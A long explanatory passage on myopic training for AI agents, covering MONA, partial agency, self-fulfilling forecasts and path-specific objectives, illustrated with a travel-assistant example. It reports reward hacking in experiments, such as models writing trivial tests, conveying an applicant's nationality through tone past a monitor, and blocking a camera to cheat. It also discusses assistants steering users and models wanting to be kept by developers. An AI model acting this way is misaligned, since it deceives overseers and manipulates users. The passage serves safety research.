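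∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, over all positions i and all j ≥ i.

The terms with j greater than i reward preparing for later words. The researchers deleted these terms, so that each computation was trained only to predict the immediate next word, and compared the resulting myopic models with ordinary ones.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which some answers required ten earlier calculations, too many to do well at the last moment. Ordinary models learned to do these calculations in advance, which is called pre-caching, even when only 1% of the answers needed them. The short-sighted models did little better than a model that always answers zero. On English text the difference was much smaller. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters had an error of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after short-sighted training, while a model with no access to earlier words had an error of 5.33. Most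 of the benefit of earlier computation therefore came from breadcrumbs, computations that help predict the present word and also happen to be useful later. Preparing for later words also added very little to the ordinary model's error, since a model that used its stored computations but was trained only for the present word reached 3.26. In a second family of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching was more important in larger models.

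Later work looks for particular plans inside models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word that both causes it to write the word and shapes what comes before it. The study tested Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model internally represents "accountant" and therefore writes "an". Switching off such representations made the model less likely to choose "an" where it was correct. Smaller models often failed the task, but strengthening the same representations in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models made them succeed more often.

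Longer plans were rare. When completing a rhyming couplet, the largest model found a rhyme about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen could make it use a different rhyme by altering its internal representation of the word, but the rest of the line did little to prepare for the new one. Earlier research had found more planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model from Anthropic, which chose "rabbit" before writing the line that led up to it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that predicting existing text gives a model little reason to plan, since it always receives the correct next word, whatever it predicted. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own text has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may have more reason to plan.

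Their strict definition matters because finding information about a later word inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes the places in a network where researchers can detect such information from the places where changing it alters the output. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes a test that can tell planning from improvisation, in which a model produces a coherent result without having aimed at it.

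Models that reason in writing also seem to look only a short way ahead internally, which Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) call a "myopic horizon" in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*. They trained small add-on networks to predict a model's eventual answer from its internal state at each point in its reasoning. In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a list. The add-on network was no more accurate than guessing until the model had counted the last digit, when its accuracy jumped above 90%. On easier questions, the internal state gave a rough hint of the answer early on.

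Despite these findings, such a model can still follow a long plan by writing it down. If its notes read "first persuade the user that hotels don't matter", it only needs to look back at them, even if its internal state never represents anything beyond the next line. The models in these studies are also small by 2026 standards, and both forms of looking ahead that researchers measured across models increased with size.

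None of these experiments measures concern for later instructions. For an assistant, a single step is one message, which can contain a whole couplet or chain of reasoning, so a per-step agent could plan every word of it and still be indifferent to what the user asks next. To test for this concern, researchers could give an assistant two versions of the York train request, one of which reveals that the user will ask for a hotel afterwards. If the assistant gives the 8-point answer only when it expects the hotel request, it is giving up reward now to get an easier instruction later.

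### Wanting reward and wanting to be kept

Some models may have learned to pursue the score itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can also earn high rewards without doing this, by acting on well-trained habits. In ordinary chat, a model may rely on rough ideas of what pleases users, yet reason about graders when a task resembles its training. Reward-seekers usually behave like models that sincerely follow their developers' wishes, but researchers can tell them apart by changing what the model believes and observing whether its behaviour follows the developer or the grader.

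A reward-seeking model can be myopic if it seeks only the reward for its present answer. It would then choose between plain and steering answers as a per-step agent does. But the paper notes that a model may also seek reward as a means to another goal, in which case its horizon depends on that goal.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* reports various signs that existing models are *fitness-seeking*, meaning roughly that they are driven to do whatever training or developers select for. It distinguishes models that would be content with a high score from models that want influence over the versions developers go on to deploy. The first kind is easy to satisfy, since developers can award the score. The second kind has a stake in the future even if training rewarded only immediate results. It is hard to tell which kind a given model is. When offered small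 rewards to reveal what it wanted, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having preferences of its own, and the post leaves open how far to believe it.

If a model wants developers to keep it, its beliefs about how they choose between versions can affect its answers before they choose. It has a reason to give the plain answer if it believes they compare immediate ratings, but the steering answer if it believes they compare whole sessions, even if every update in its training used γ = 0.

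## Can an agent be trained one step at a time and still carry out long tasks?

Training with γ = 0 has a drawback even when it produces the short-sighted agent that developers wanted. A per-step assistant has no reason to email a hotel about late check-in, since the answer arrives later, just as it has no reason to search for a hotel in the first place. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the trainers can give the email no points, reward the hotel's helpful reply, and let the algorithm pass credit back to the email. With γ = 0, someone has to decide at once whether sending the email was a good idea.

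*MONA* adds that decision to the reward. At each step, an overseer (a person or another model) judges how much the step is likely to help with the rest of the task. Its developers at Google DeepMind call this judgement *non-myopic approval*. An overseer might give the hotel search 0.8 points because searches usually lead to good bookings, and the assistant keeps those points even if this search finds nothing.

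### Two sources of foresight

Let sᵢ be the situation at step i, where a step is one message or tool call, and let aᵢ be the action. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + expected value of [γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

while MONA favours the action with the highest value of

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. To train a language model this way, the developers cut each recorded session into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run a standard algorithm as if every step were a complete episode.

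Either method can produce an agent that prepares for the future. In a blog post about *MONA*, three of the developers call the ordinary kind "foresight-via-optimization", because the algorithm finds whatever sequences of actions end in a high score, including ones that nobody understands. MONA relies on "foresight-via-reward", in which an overseer rewards actions that it predicts will be useful.

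The difference matters for *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score in a way that its designers would reject. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that raise the score only in combination. For example, an agent might cover a camera at one step so that it can cheat unseen at the next. Ordinary training reinforces covering the camera because the cheating that follows scores well. Under MONA, covering the camera gets only the reward for that step, and an overseer who sees no use in it will probably approve of it less than of a normal step, even without working out what it is for.

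*MONA* also includes a proof, based on a causal diagram, that an ordinary agent has an instrumental control incentive over every later situation and reward, whereas a MONA agent has one only over the present situation, the immediate reward and the approval. Because approval is included, a MONA agent can still gain by getting the overseer to overrate the present step.

### Three experiments

MONA's developers built three tasks in which an agent could cheat over several steps. They gave ordinary training and MONA the same feedback, so the two differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

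In the first task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A judge model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model typically repeated one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. This earned a high reward, but the programs did badly on better tests that the developers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

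In *43*, a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the MONA version didn't write trivial tests too, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner thought the judge model had probably favoured varied tests without being told to, and said the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. The result therefore depends partly on an overseer with a rough sense of what good tests look like. Lindner considers this realistic, because a person would also find ten copies of one test odd. Sometimes the model cheated within a single step, by writing a program that listed the right answer to each test. MONA doesn't prevent this, and the developers relied on the length penalty to discourage it.

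In the second task, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to accept the application. The developers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average about 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

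With ordinary training, the model scored well above this, although a monitor almost never detected nationality in the summaries. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when they were Welsh. Its score fell sharply when the developers changed only the nationality in the application. The MONA version scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

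A later revision of *MONA* gives evidence that the monitor had not taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the developers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. The revision also examines whether the cheating took two steps. Early in ordinary training, an untrained copy of the model could use the slanted summaries nearly as well as the trained decision-maker, so little coordination was necessary. Later, the summaries worked best with the decision-maker that had trained alongside them. The revision adds a failed experiment in which two agents could have colluded in a series of auctions but settled on competitive bidding under both methods.

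In the third task, the agent should push one of two blocks on a small grid into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in. The agent can cheat by first putting a block in front of the camera, then pushing both blocks in to score twice. The developers based the approval on a policy that does the job properly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the developers' released data that the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the job as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA also corrected an agent that began by always cheating, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick. When the developers added large random errors to the approval, the agent needed to look several steps ahead to do the job reliably, but looking too far ahead brought the cheating back.

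### What the agent gives up

In the coding and loan tasks, the reward that MONA gave up came from cheating. These tasks favour the method because its developers chose ones in which the reward was wrong. When the reward is right, the agent may lose something valuable. The developers' example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who shared those experts' judgment would probably not have rewarded it. The developers advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, whose reward hacking people could usually detect and correct.

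A MONA agent can still surpass its overseer. *MONA* proves that if the approval is the score an expert would expect to reach from the next situation, the agent does at least as well as the expert on that score. At each step, the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Lindner compares the overseer to a student's supervisor, who can recognise an excellent research proposal without being able to come up with it.

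Nobody knows how far this advantage goes. Filan thinks a top player might have approved of move 37 after studying it, but points out that some of Go programs' unusual openings make sense to people only after ten more moves. Filan suggested training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur and measuring how much better than the amateur it becomes. Lindner liked the idea, and the result would show how much performance is lost by training one step at a time more clearly than tasks designed to contain a hack.

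For everyday tasks, approval may not need to be very good. In the comments on the *MONA* blog post, Rohin Shah, another of the developers, considers an agent that books a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve a click on the menu, but would then approve going back and clicking on the booking page, so the agent would waste a few clicks and still book the table. Shah suggests steps of perhaps a hundred clicks each. With larger steps, the overseer makes fewer decisions, but the agent has more room to cheat within a step. The developers recommend the largest step that an overseer can judge accurately.

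### Where approval comes from

MONA works only if the overseer approves a step based on how promising it looks, without checking how it turns out. The developers showed this in the loan task by changing how they calculated approval. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used that decision's score as approval for the summary. Training was still short-sighted, but approval now depended on the result. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone again, because a slanted summary led the frozen copy to the profitable decision.

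*MONA* ranks six ways of forming approval, from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves steps that would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. The overseer delegates the prediction to a more powerful forecaster, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer actually finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the score.
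5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer uses the result.
6. The overseer waits for the real outcome and gives each step its share of the credit, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

The main experiments used the second method. Even the third method, in which nobody observes an outcome, can fail. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality in a summary and forecast a profitable decision. The overseer would then reward the summary without knowing why the forecast was high.

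Heath began to test other points on this scale in the grid task, using approval from two small models that predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once. One of the two models had learned from examples of cheating, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that MONA works when nobody can recognise the cheating.

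### Approval in the four cases

In costly steering, the plain train recommendation earns 10 points immediately and the steering answer earns 8. If the overseer doesn't notice the steering and expects the hotel booking to score 4 after either answer, the totals are 14 and 12, so the assistant still gives the plain recommendation. If the overseer notices and takes off 3 points, the steering answer's total falls to 9. But if the trainers set approval equal to the score that the user later gives the booking, the totals are 14 and 18, as in ordinary training with γ = 1.

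The table gives the corresponding totals for all four cases. For blocking cancellation, the room earns points only at the end of the instruction, so the total for the first step includes only approval. An overseer who overlooks that the room is non-refundable still allows for a 30% chance that the user cancels, and expects 0.7 × 9 = 6.3.

| Case | Plain | Influence, overseer misses it | Influence, overseer objects | Influence, approval from later scores |
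|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly steering | 14 | 12 | 9 | 18 |
| Free steering | 14 | 14 | 11 | 20 |
| Profitable steering | 14 | 15 | 12 | 21 |
| Blocking cancellation | 7 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 9 |

An inattentive overseer is therefore enough to prevent steering that lowers the agent's immediate reward, but not steering that the user rewards immediately. When steering doesn't change the immediate reward, the agent still has no incentive either way.

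The overseer could also approve of steering. Costly steering becomes the better option once the overseer rates it more than 2 points above the plain answer, and a travel company that wanted quick bookings might tell its overseers to rate it that highly. The assistant would then learn to steer without looking ahead.

The agent could also try to persuade the overseer within the step, for example by noting that most travellers are grateful to skip the comparison. The developers let agents explain their actions, but concede that this makes single-step hacking more likely. If the user is the overseer, the remark about hotels is itself such an argument, made to the person who awards the approval.

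Shah recommends letting the overseer see the immediate result of each step, which would prevent simple mistakes by an agent that clicks through web pages. But for an assistant, that result is often the user's next message. An overseer who reads "any room will do" before scoring the recommendation has already seen the steering succeed, and may think the message shows that the customer is satisfied.

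### Can an overseer foresee enough without foreseeing too much?

*MONA* also proves that perfect forecasts of later reward make the agent optimal by the ordinary standard. In York, the ordinary optimum with γ = 1 is to steer, so an overseer who forecast the user's scores perfectly would bring steering back without observing any outcomes.

Filan put to Lindner a similar objection that Richard Ngo raised in 2020. In Ngo's example, an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and its supervisor wants a bestseller. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book. If the book will contain persuasive propaganda for AI, the supervisor may fall for the imagined propaganda, or may predict that the book will sell but not realise that the propaganda is the reason. Either way, the first paragraph gets a high score, and training reinforces the plan behind it.

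The difficulty extends to other ambitious tasks. To train an agent to build a rocket, an overseer must know which nuts and bolts will matter months later. Someone who can predict in that much detail can probably also predict that a manipulative plan will succeed, and might reward its first step. An overseer who predicts less precisely avoids this danger but can't teach the agent to build the rocket. The trainers could wait until the end of the task and then score each step separately, but an overseer who has already been manipulated would give high scores to all the steps that led to the manipulation.

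A mathematical version of the objection says that short-sighted training isn't inherently different from the ordinary kind. Let M(s, a) be the total that a MONA agent receives for action a in situation s. Ordinary training then has the same best policy if its reward is

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions available there. Take costly steering with the overseer who misses it, so that M is 14 for the plain answer and 12 for the steering answer. The hotel request is then worth 4 or 10. With γ = 1, the equivalent rewards for the first answer are 14 − 4 = 10 and 12 − 10 = 2. When ordinary training adds the second instruction, it gets 14 and 12 again.

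The equivalence doesn't show that the two kinds of feedback are equally safe in practice. In the example, the equivalent reward subtracts 6 points from the steering answer, exactly what steering will gain later, and ordinary training then adds them back. Trainers who already had the approval scores would have no reason to do this. The reward they would more naturally choose, the user's rating of each answer, favours steering.

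Supporters of approval add that its errors tend to do less damage. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points. A person approving each move would not have approved of the circling. A critic can answer that a person awarding the points by hand would have stopped it too. The disagreement then depends on whether people can judge a step without estimating its consequences. Often they can. For example, an overseer may object to the remark about hotels simply because an assistant shouldn't discourage its user from comparing prices. But such rules help less when the agent has found a strategy nobody has considered. Some supporters would keep the overseer more capable than the agent by providing AI help, such as two models that argue for and against each step.

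Lindner accepted that a policy like Ngo's novelist could be optimal under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it, because an agent that doesn't already plan to deceive would have to stumble on early steps that overseers preferred. Filan replied that small steps might be enough. In a deliberately far-fetched example, an AI accidentally makes a chemical that leaves its overseer slightly woozy and happy. If the overseer expects to approve of the result and therefore approves now, training will favour stronger versions of the chemical.

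Lindner and Filan agreed that the danger arises when an overseer can foresee a plan's good result but not the bad way it comes about. An overseer who foresees neither has no special reason to reward the plan, and one who foresees both will reject it. Lindner thought the dangerous combination was rare outside cases such as prediction markets. Filan suggested another case, in which an AI sets up a company or computer program with a goal, and the overseer can predict that the company or program will reach the goal but not how.

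Steering a user seems to be an easy way to reach this combination. Past ratings make it simple to predict that the user will be satisfied, but no single rating shows that this happened by changing what the user expects. A model that learned to forecast ratings from past sessions could therefore approve of steering, as the retrained predictor of session totals did, without representing why it works. A safer overseer would judge the answer by what the user asked for and give no credit for making the second request easier.

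As with any training at γ = 0, the agent might still acquire a long-term goal of its own. The *MONA* blog post concedes that the agent could then choose a single action that commits its later selves to pursuing that goal.

### Long forecasts from short-sighted models

MONA needs forecasts of how each step will turn out, and a short-sighted model may give poor ones even if it is good at forecasting. If trainers always score its answers within a month, they can only score an answer about an event three months away on how convincing it looks, so the model may learn to write impressive arguments instead of accurate forecasts. In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun proposes a way around this for models that care only about their score in the near future.

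Suppose that in August someone wants to know what a room in York will cost in November. The trainers ask the model in August what it will forecast in September, in September what it will forecast in October, and in October what the price will be. They score each answer against the next one, and the October answer against the real price. The model scores best in October by predicting the price accurately, so it scores best in September by predicting that accurate October answer, and in August by predicting the September one. Each answer is scored within a month, but the real price still affects every forecast.

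The method resembles *temporal-difference learning*, a standard technique that corrects each estimate towards the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here V(s) is the present forecast, V(s′) is the next one, and α sets the size of the correction. In the York chain, γ is 1 and the reward r is zero until the real price arrives. The main difference is that temporal-difference learning is meant to make a model better at predicting, whereas Arun wants to give a model that can already predict well a reason to do so. That reason disappears if the model doesn't believe the trainers will score it as promised.

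Errors can also build up along the chain. If the model predicts that each later forecast will be slightly too optimistic, it has an incentive to match them, although training on the actual forecasts penalises this bias. The final measurement must also be trustworthy, because a model that predicts someone will tamper with the measurement will forecast the false reading.

Forecasts become less reliable when they affect the result. In Arun's example, several AI companies ask a model whether their competitors will slow down. It forecasts that they won't, so each company speeds up and the forecast comes true. The problem may be harder to deal with if the model also acts between forecasts, as an assistant would. It could predict that the user will be happy with any hotel, then earn its points by persuading the user to expect less.

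Arun also warns against training another agent to score well on such forecasts. In the York example, using accurate forecasts as approval would restore the totals of 14 and 18, and the assistant would learn to steer from a series of scores that each covered only a short period ahead. The method suits questions whose answers the assistant can't change better, such as the price of a room in November.

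## Can an agent plan ahead but leave the user's instructions out of its planning?

A short horizon removes useful foresight along with the harmful kind. An assistant that ignores the hotel score has no reason to steer the user towards an easy booking, but it also has no reason to choose a train that arrives before the hotel's reception closes. Both choices affect the hotel score later, steering by changing the user's wishes and the train by changing the arrival time. An agent with partial agency could consider the arrival time but ignore its effect on the user's wishes, because it disregards certain channels of influence rather than periods of time, as a myopic agent does.

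### Three pictures of one idea

In *Partial Agency*, Demski approaches the idea from three directions, of which game theory gives the most exact. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies of the others. If the other players know an agent's strategy x, it affects the agent's payoff twice, directly through the agent's moves and indirectly because the others adjust to it. Let u(x, y) be the payoff from playing x when the others expect y. An equilibrium strategy x* is then a value of x that maximises

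u(x, x*).

The agent varies its own moves and treats the others' expectations as fixed, although both depend on the same strategy. A stop-gradient does the same thing in neural network training.

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, they crash and lose 10 points each. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. In the equilibrium where both drivers choose at random, each goes straight 10% of the time and loses 0.1 points on average. A driver known for always going straight would gain 1 point, because the other would always swerve. The equilibrium driver misses this gain by ignoring how a reputation would affect the other driver's choice.

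The same calculation applies to costly steering. Let s be the probability that the assistant gives the steering answer and w the probability that the user will accept any room. The expected total is

(10 − 2s) + (4 + 6w).

A stop-gradient on w makes training ignore how w rises with s, so only the loss of 2 points remains. Training then discourages steering, as it does with γ = 0, but the hotel score still counts in full.

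This connects to myopia when the game is repeated. A driver who plays chicken against the same opponent every day could accept a few crashes to become known for never swerving. A driver trained with a separate reward for each round learns not to accept those crashes, even when the reputation would increase the reward over the whole series.

Demski's third picture, directionality, applies to desires as well as maps. When the world doesn't match what a person wants, the person usually tries to change the world, not the desire. An assistant would need a similar asymmetry, so that it chooses bookings to suit the user's wishes and never tries to change those wishes. Demski lists not manipulating people and respecting an off button among the behaviours that might be cases of partial agency.

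### Forecasts that make themselves true

Per-step myopia does not produce directionality, because an agent can change the world to fit its output within a single step. Suppose that the York assistant displays a forecast of the user's next request, much as a phone suggests replies, and that the grader scores the forecast's accuracy as part of that step. If the assistant shows a 90% chance that the user will ask for any available room, the suggestion leads 90% of users to do so. If it shows 40%, only 40% do. Both forecasts are exactly right. With a penalty equal to the squared error, showing x when the true probability is q costs on average

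(x − q)² + q(1 − q).

The 90% forecast has a loss of 0.09 and the 40% forecast has a loss of 0.24, so an agent that minimizes loss at each step separately shows the 90% forecast. It steers the user even though it gives no weight to later steps.

A stop-gradient solves half of this problem. An agent that treats q as fixed gains nothing by making users more predictable, and only moves x towards q. But x equals q at both 40% and 90%, so the agent could settle on either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the same concern about purely predictive AI, which in effect chooses which self-fulfilling prophecy to give. A predictor that maximised long-term accuracy would be worse, since it could gain by making the world more predictable.

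People do adapt to predictions in this way. In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants repeatedly chose whether to take one box or two while an AI predicted their choice. The AI followed a fixed policy, which the participants didn't know, and never updated its predictions. Its accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people changed their behaviour. Someone who looked only at the accuracy might have concluded that the AI was getting better. Accuracy rose mainly when the AI always predicted two boxes and stayed fairly stable when it always predicted one, so not every prediction fulfils itself.

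Demski also tried a broader definition that would cover self-fulfilling forecasts. Under this definition, an agent is myopic if it refuses some *Pareto improvements*, changes in its behaviour that would raise some of its rewards and lower none. An agent that takes every Pareto improvement acts as if it used one fixed set of weights for all its decisions. A forecaster that shows 40% when 90% would score better refuses an improvement, so it counts as myopic even though the gain it misses is immediate.

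Demski disliked this definition because it describes only what the agent fails to do. An assistant that deliberately leaves the user's wishes alone would meet it, and so would one that is merely bad at its job. The definition also ignores learning, since an agent can't make an improvement until it has discovered what situation it is in.

### Objectives that stop at the output

Hubinger wanted to specify what the agent does care about. An objective can concern the state of the world, the agent's own experience or the agent's output. Hubinger thought an objective about the world leads too easily to full agency, in which the agent uses every available channel. An agent that cares about its own experience might gather resources to run simulations of itself having the experiences it prefers. The remaining option is an objective about the agent's output. An assistant with this objective would try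 to write the recommendation that best fits the timetable and the request, without considering what happens after the user reads it.

Demski objected that such a goal can encode an ordinary goal about the world. In costly steering with γ = 1, for example, the goal could be a list that gives the plain answer 14 points and the steering answer 18, their expected totals. The list never mentions the user, yet an agent that follows it steers. Hubinger conceded that requiring a simple list would not be the right fix, and asked instead for a function of the output "that doesn't go through the consequences of said output". The restriction then applies to how the scores were produced, which nobody can tell from the list alone.

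*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) places a similar restriction on the training process. The proposed predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed set of data. Its training is *consequence-invariant*: no part of the process rewards, ranks or selects a predictor for the effects of releasing its predictions. This also rules out choosing between trained copies by their errors after deployment, the kind of outer selection that taught Krueger and colleagues' learners to cooperate. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. In the York example, it could report that the steering answer would probably lead the user to accept any room, but its training would not have rewarded it for that result.

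When several forecasts would each come true, separate code chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can audit. For the suggested request, developers might prefer the forecast closest to what users would ask for if they saw no suggestion. Somebody still has to decide which forecast the code should choose.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

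probability ≤ C × R.

To define R, they group untrained, randomly initialised predictors by their performance on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that both are small because a harmful plan needs many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards those errors. The sizes of C and R have not yet been shown for a real system. The argument also does not cover harms that a single mistaken prediction could cause, such as steering a user in York with one passing remark.

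An assistant can steer toward an outcome even if the predictor inside it doesn't favor any outcome. If the surrounding code uses the predictor to estimate how many points each answer will bring and sends the one with the highest total, the assistant will choose an answer predicted to bring 18 points over one predicted to bring 14, and so steer toward more points.

### Cutting one path

Causal diagrams give Hubinger's phrase about consequences a precise meaning. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a diagram with one decision, some choice of numbers creates an instrumental control incentive over a variable if and only if a route along the arrows leads from the decision through that variable to a reward.

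Everitt and colleagues remove such an incentive from a content recommender by rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would make if posts had not changed the user's opinions. That model must not learn the effects of earlier posts, so they suggest training it to predict the clicks on each post when a user sees only that post.

The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues extend this to agents that act over many steps. Let Z be the delicate part of the world and ā a default action. The agent scores an action a by

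U(a, Z_ā),

the total it would get by taking action a if Z developed as it would have done after ā. The modified diagram has no arrows from the agent's action to Z, so the agent has no incentive to control Z. It can still count effects that reach its score by other routes, however far ahead they lie.

Suppose the best train scores 10 but reaches York after reception closes, which takes 3 points off the hotel booking, and an earlier train scores 9. The assistant can add the remark against comparing hotels to either recommendation, but loses 2 points if it does. The path-specific agent treats the user's wishes as delicate and uses a plain answer as the default.

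| Answer | Train | Hotel | Per-instruction total | Ordinary total, γ = 1 | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late train, plain | 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Late train, steering | 8 | 7 | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| Early train, plain | 9 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| Early train, steering | 7 | 10 | 7 | 17 | 11 |

The per-instruction agent recommends the late train, which leaves the user locked out. The ordinary agent recommends the early train but also steers the user. Only the path-specific agent recommends the early train without steering, so in this example it keeps only the foresight that the user wants.

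### What exactly to leave out

The result depends on which part of the diagram the designers treat as delicate. If they choose the user's next message, the assistant loses its reason to ask whether the user minds changing trains, because a question helps only through the reply it gets. If they choose the user's wishes, the assistant still has reason to ask a neutral question, since the reply reveals wishes the user already had. But a user may agree to "Changing once is fine, isn't it?" out of politeness, without any change in what they want. A grader who goes by the reply would reward that leading question through a path the designers left open.

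An objective that holds fixed only the user's wishes still gives the assistant an incentive to block cancellation. Booking a non-refundable room doesn't affect whether the user wants to cancel, but it stops cancelling from having any effect, so it still scores 9, against 7 for an ordinary search. To remove the incentive, the designers must also hold fixed the 30% chance that a cancellation takes effect. The non-refundable room is then worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, so the assistant prefers the ordinary search.

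Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to estimate how the delicate part would have developed. A *policy baseline* simulates what would happen under a trusted policy, a *state baseline* applies a rule about how the delicate part usually changes, and a *fixed state* assumes that it doesn't change. They consider the policy baseline the most principled, though it requires a good simulation. In all three methods, the estimate must not depend on what the agent actually does, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence the delicate part.

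A bad estimate of what the user will ask for can lead the agent to plan badly even when the incentive is gone. Suppose the designers wrongly assume that the user will accept any room, including one in a hotel with an all-night reception. A late arrival then seems harmless, so the assistant recommends the late train, but the user later asks for a small hotel that locks its doors at ten.

### Judging by how the user would have changed

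A baseline can also supply the standards by which the agent's actions count as good. Carroll and colleagues call this the *natural shifts reward*:

U_NS = Σ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over all steps t and user states θ.

It scores each step by the standards the user would probably have had by then without the system. Unlike scoring by initial standards, this allows for people who would have changed their minds anyway. It also protects Bob, who would never have come to like conspiracy theories without the recommender.

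Scoring by the standards the user would have had if left alone gives the wrong result for the man who dreams of being a poet. Left alone, he would keep his ambition and never act on it, so this objective rewards the agent for pushing him into poetry, just as scoring by his initial standards does. It also rewards constant clickbait, because a user who had never seen any would still find it tempting, and the objective uses that user's standards even after the real user has become disillusioned.

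The clickbait example shows that an agent that ignores a channel also loses its reasons to avoid doing harm through it. An assistant that counts two bookings is honest about the first hotel, because honesty totals 20 points and overselling only 17. If the designers treat the user's trust as delicate and hold it fixed, overselling totals 11 + 10 = 21 and the assistant oversells. Whether holding a channel fixed helps or hurts therefore depends on whether the agent would otherwise have exploited it or taken care of it.

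Natural change is also a low standard for a system meant to help people develop. If a tutor judged its lessons by what the pupil would have come to value without them, it would get no credit for giving the pupil a new interest.

### When another variable carries the same information

*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) argues that an agent may keep manipulating people even after its designers have removed its incentive to do so. In the paper's example, a mobile game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries a flashy, expensive mace. The player loses, decides that the mace is better than a cheaper sword of equal power, and buys one. The designers therefore make the matching system predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

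But the match also teaches the player how to fight with a mace. In the system's data, the players who learn about maces are the same ones who come to overrate them, so their purchases could depend on either the knowledge or the ranking. If the system attributes the purchases to the knowledge, holding the ranking fixed won't stop it from promoting the mace. The system can't learn otherwise from the data if every player who learns about the mace also comes to prefer it. If there are a few exceptions, they may be unusual, such as an artist who buys the mace for its looks, and the system would then plan as if every player were like the artist.

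The same could happen in York if the remark about hotels also shortened the conversation. An assistant that had learned to predict easy bookings from short conversations would still have a reason to make the remark, even if its planning held the user's wishes fixed.

Everitt agreed that removing a control incentive doesn't rule out side effects. Armstrong thought the problem was more serious, because the agent can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments alone can't determine path-specific effects, except for effects within one step. Nobody can observe a user who heard the remark but developed as if the assistant had never made it. A simulation can produce that case, but only if it models the user correctly.

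Koen Holtman gave an example where the method does work in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post. A site shows each user five posts in a row, and the user leaves as soon as they don't click on one. Each post about cats has a 50% chance of a click. The first post about pandas has a 40% chance, but anyone who clicks on it becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks on every panda post after it. Five panda posts earn 2 clicks on average and five cat posts about 0.97, so an ordinary recommender chooses pandas. A recommender that ignores the change of opinion calculates only about 0.66 clicks for the pandas and chooses cats. Holtman described this as a type of myopia, in which the agent does less to change people's minds than would get the most clicks. But the recommender would still change opinions if every post on the site did so.

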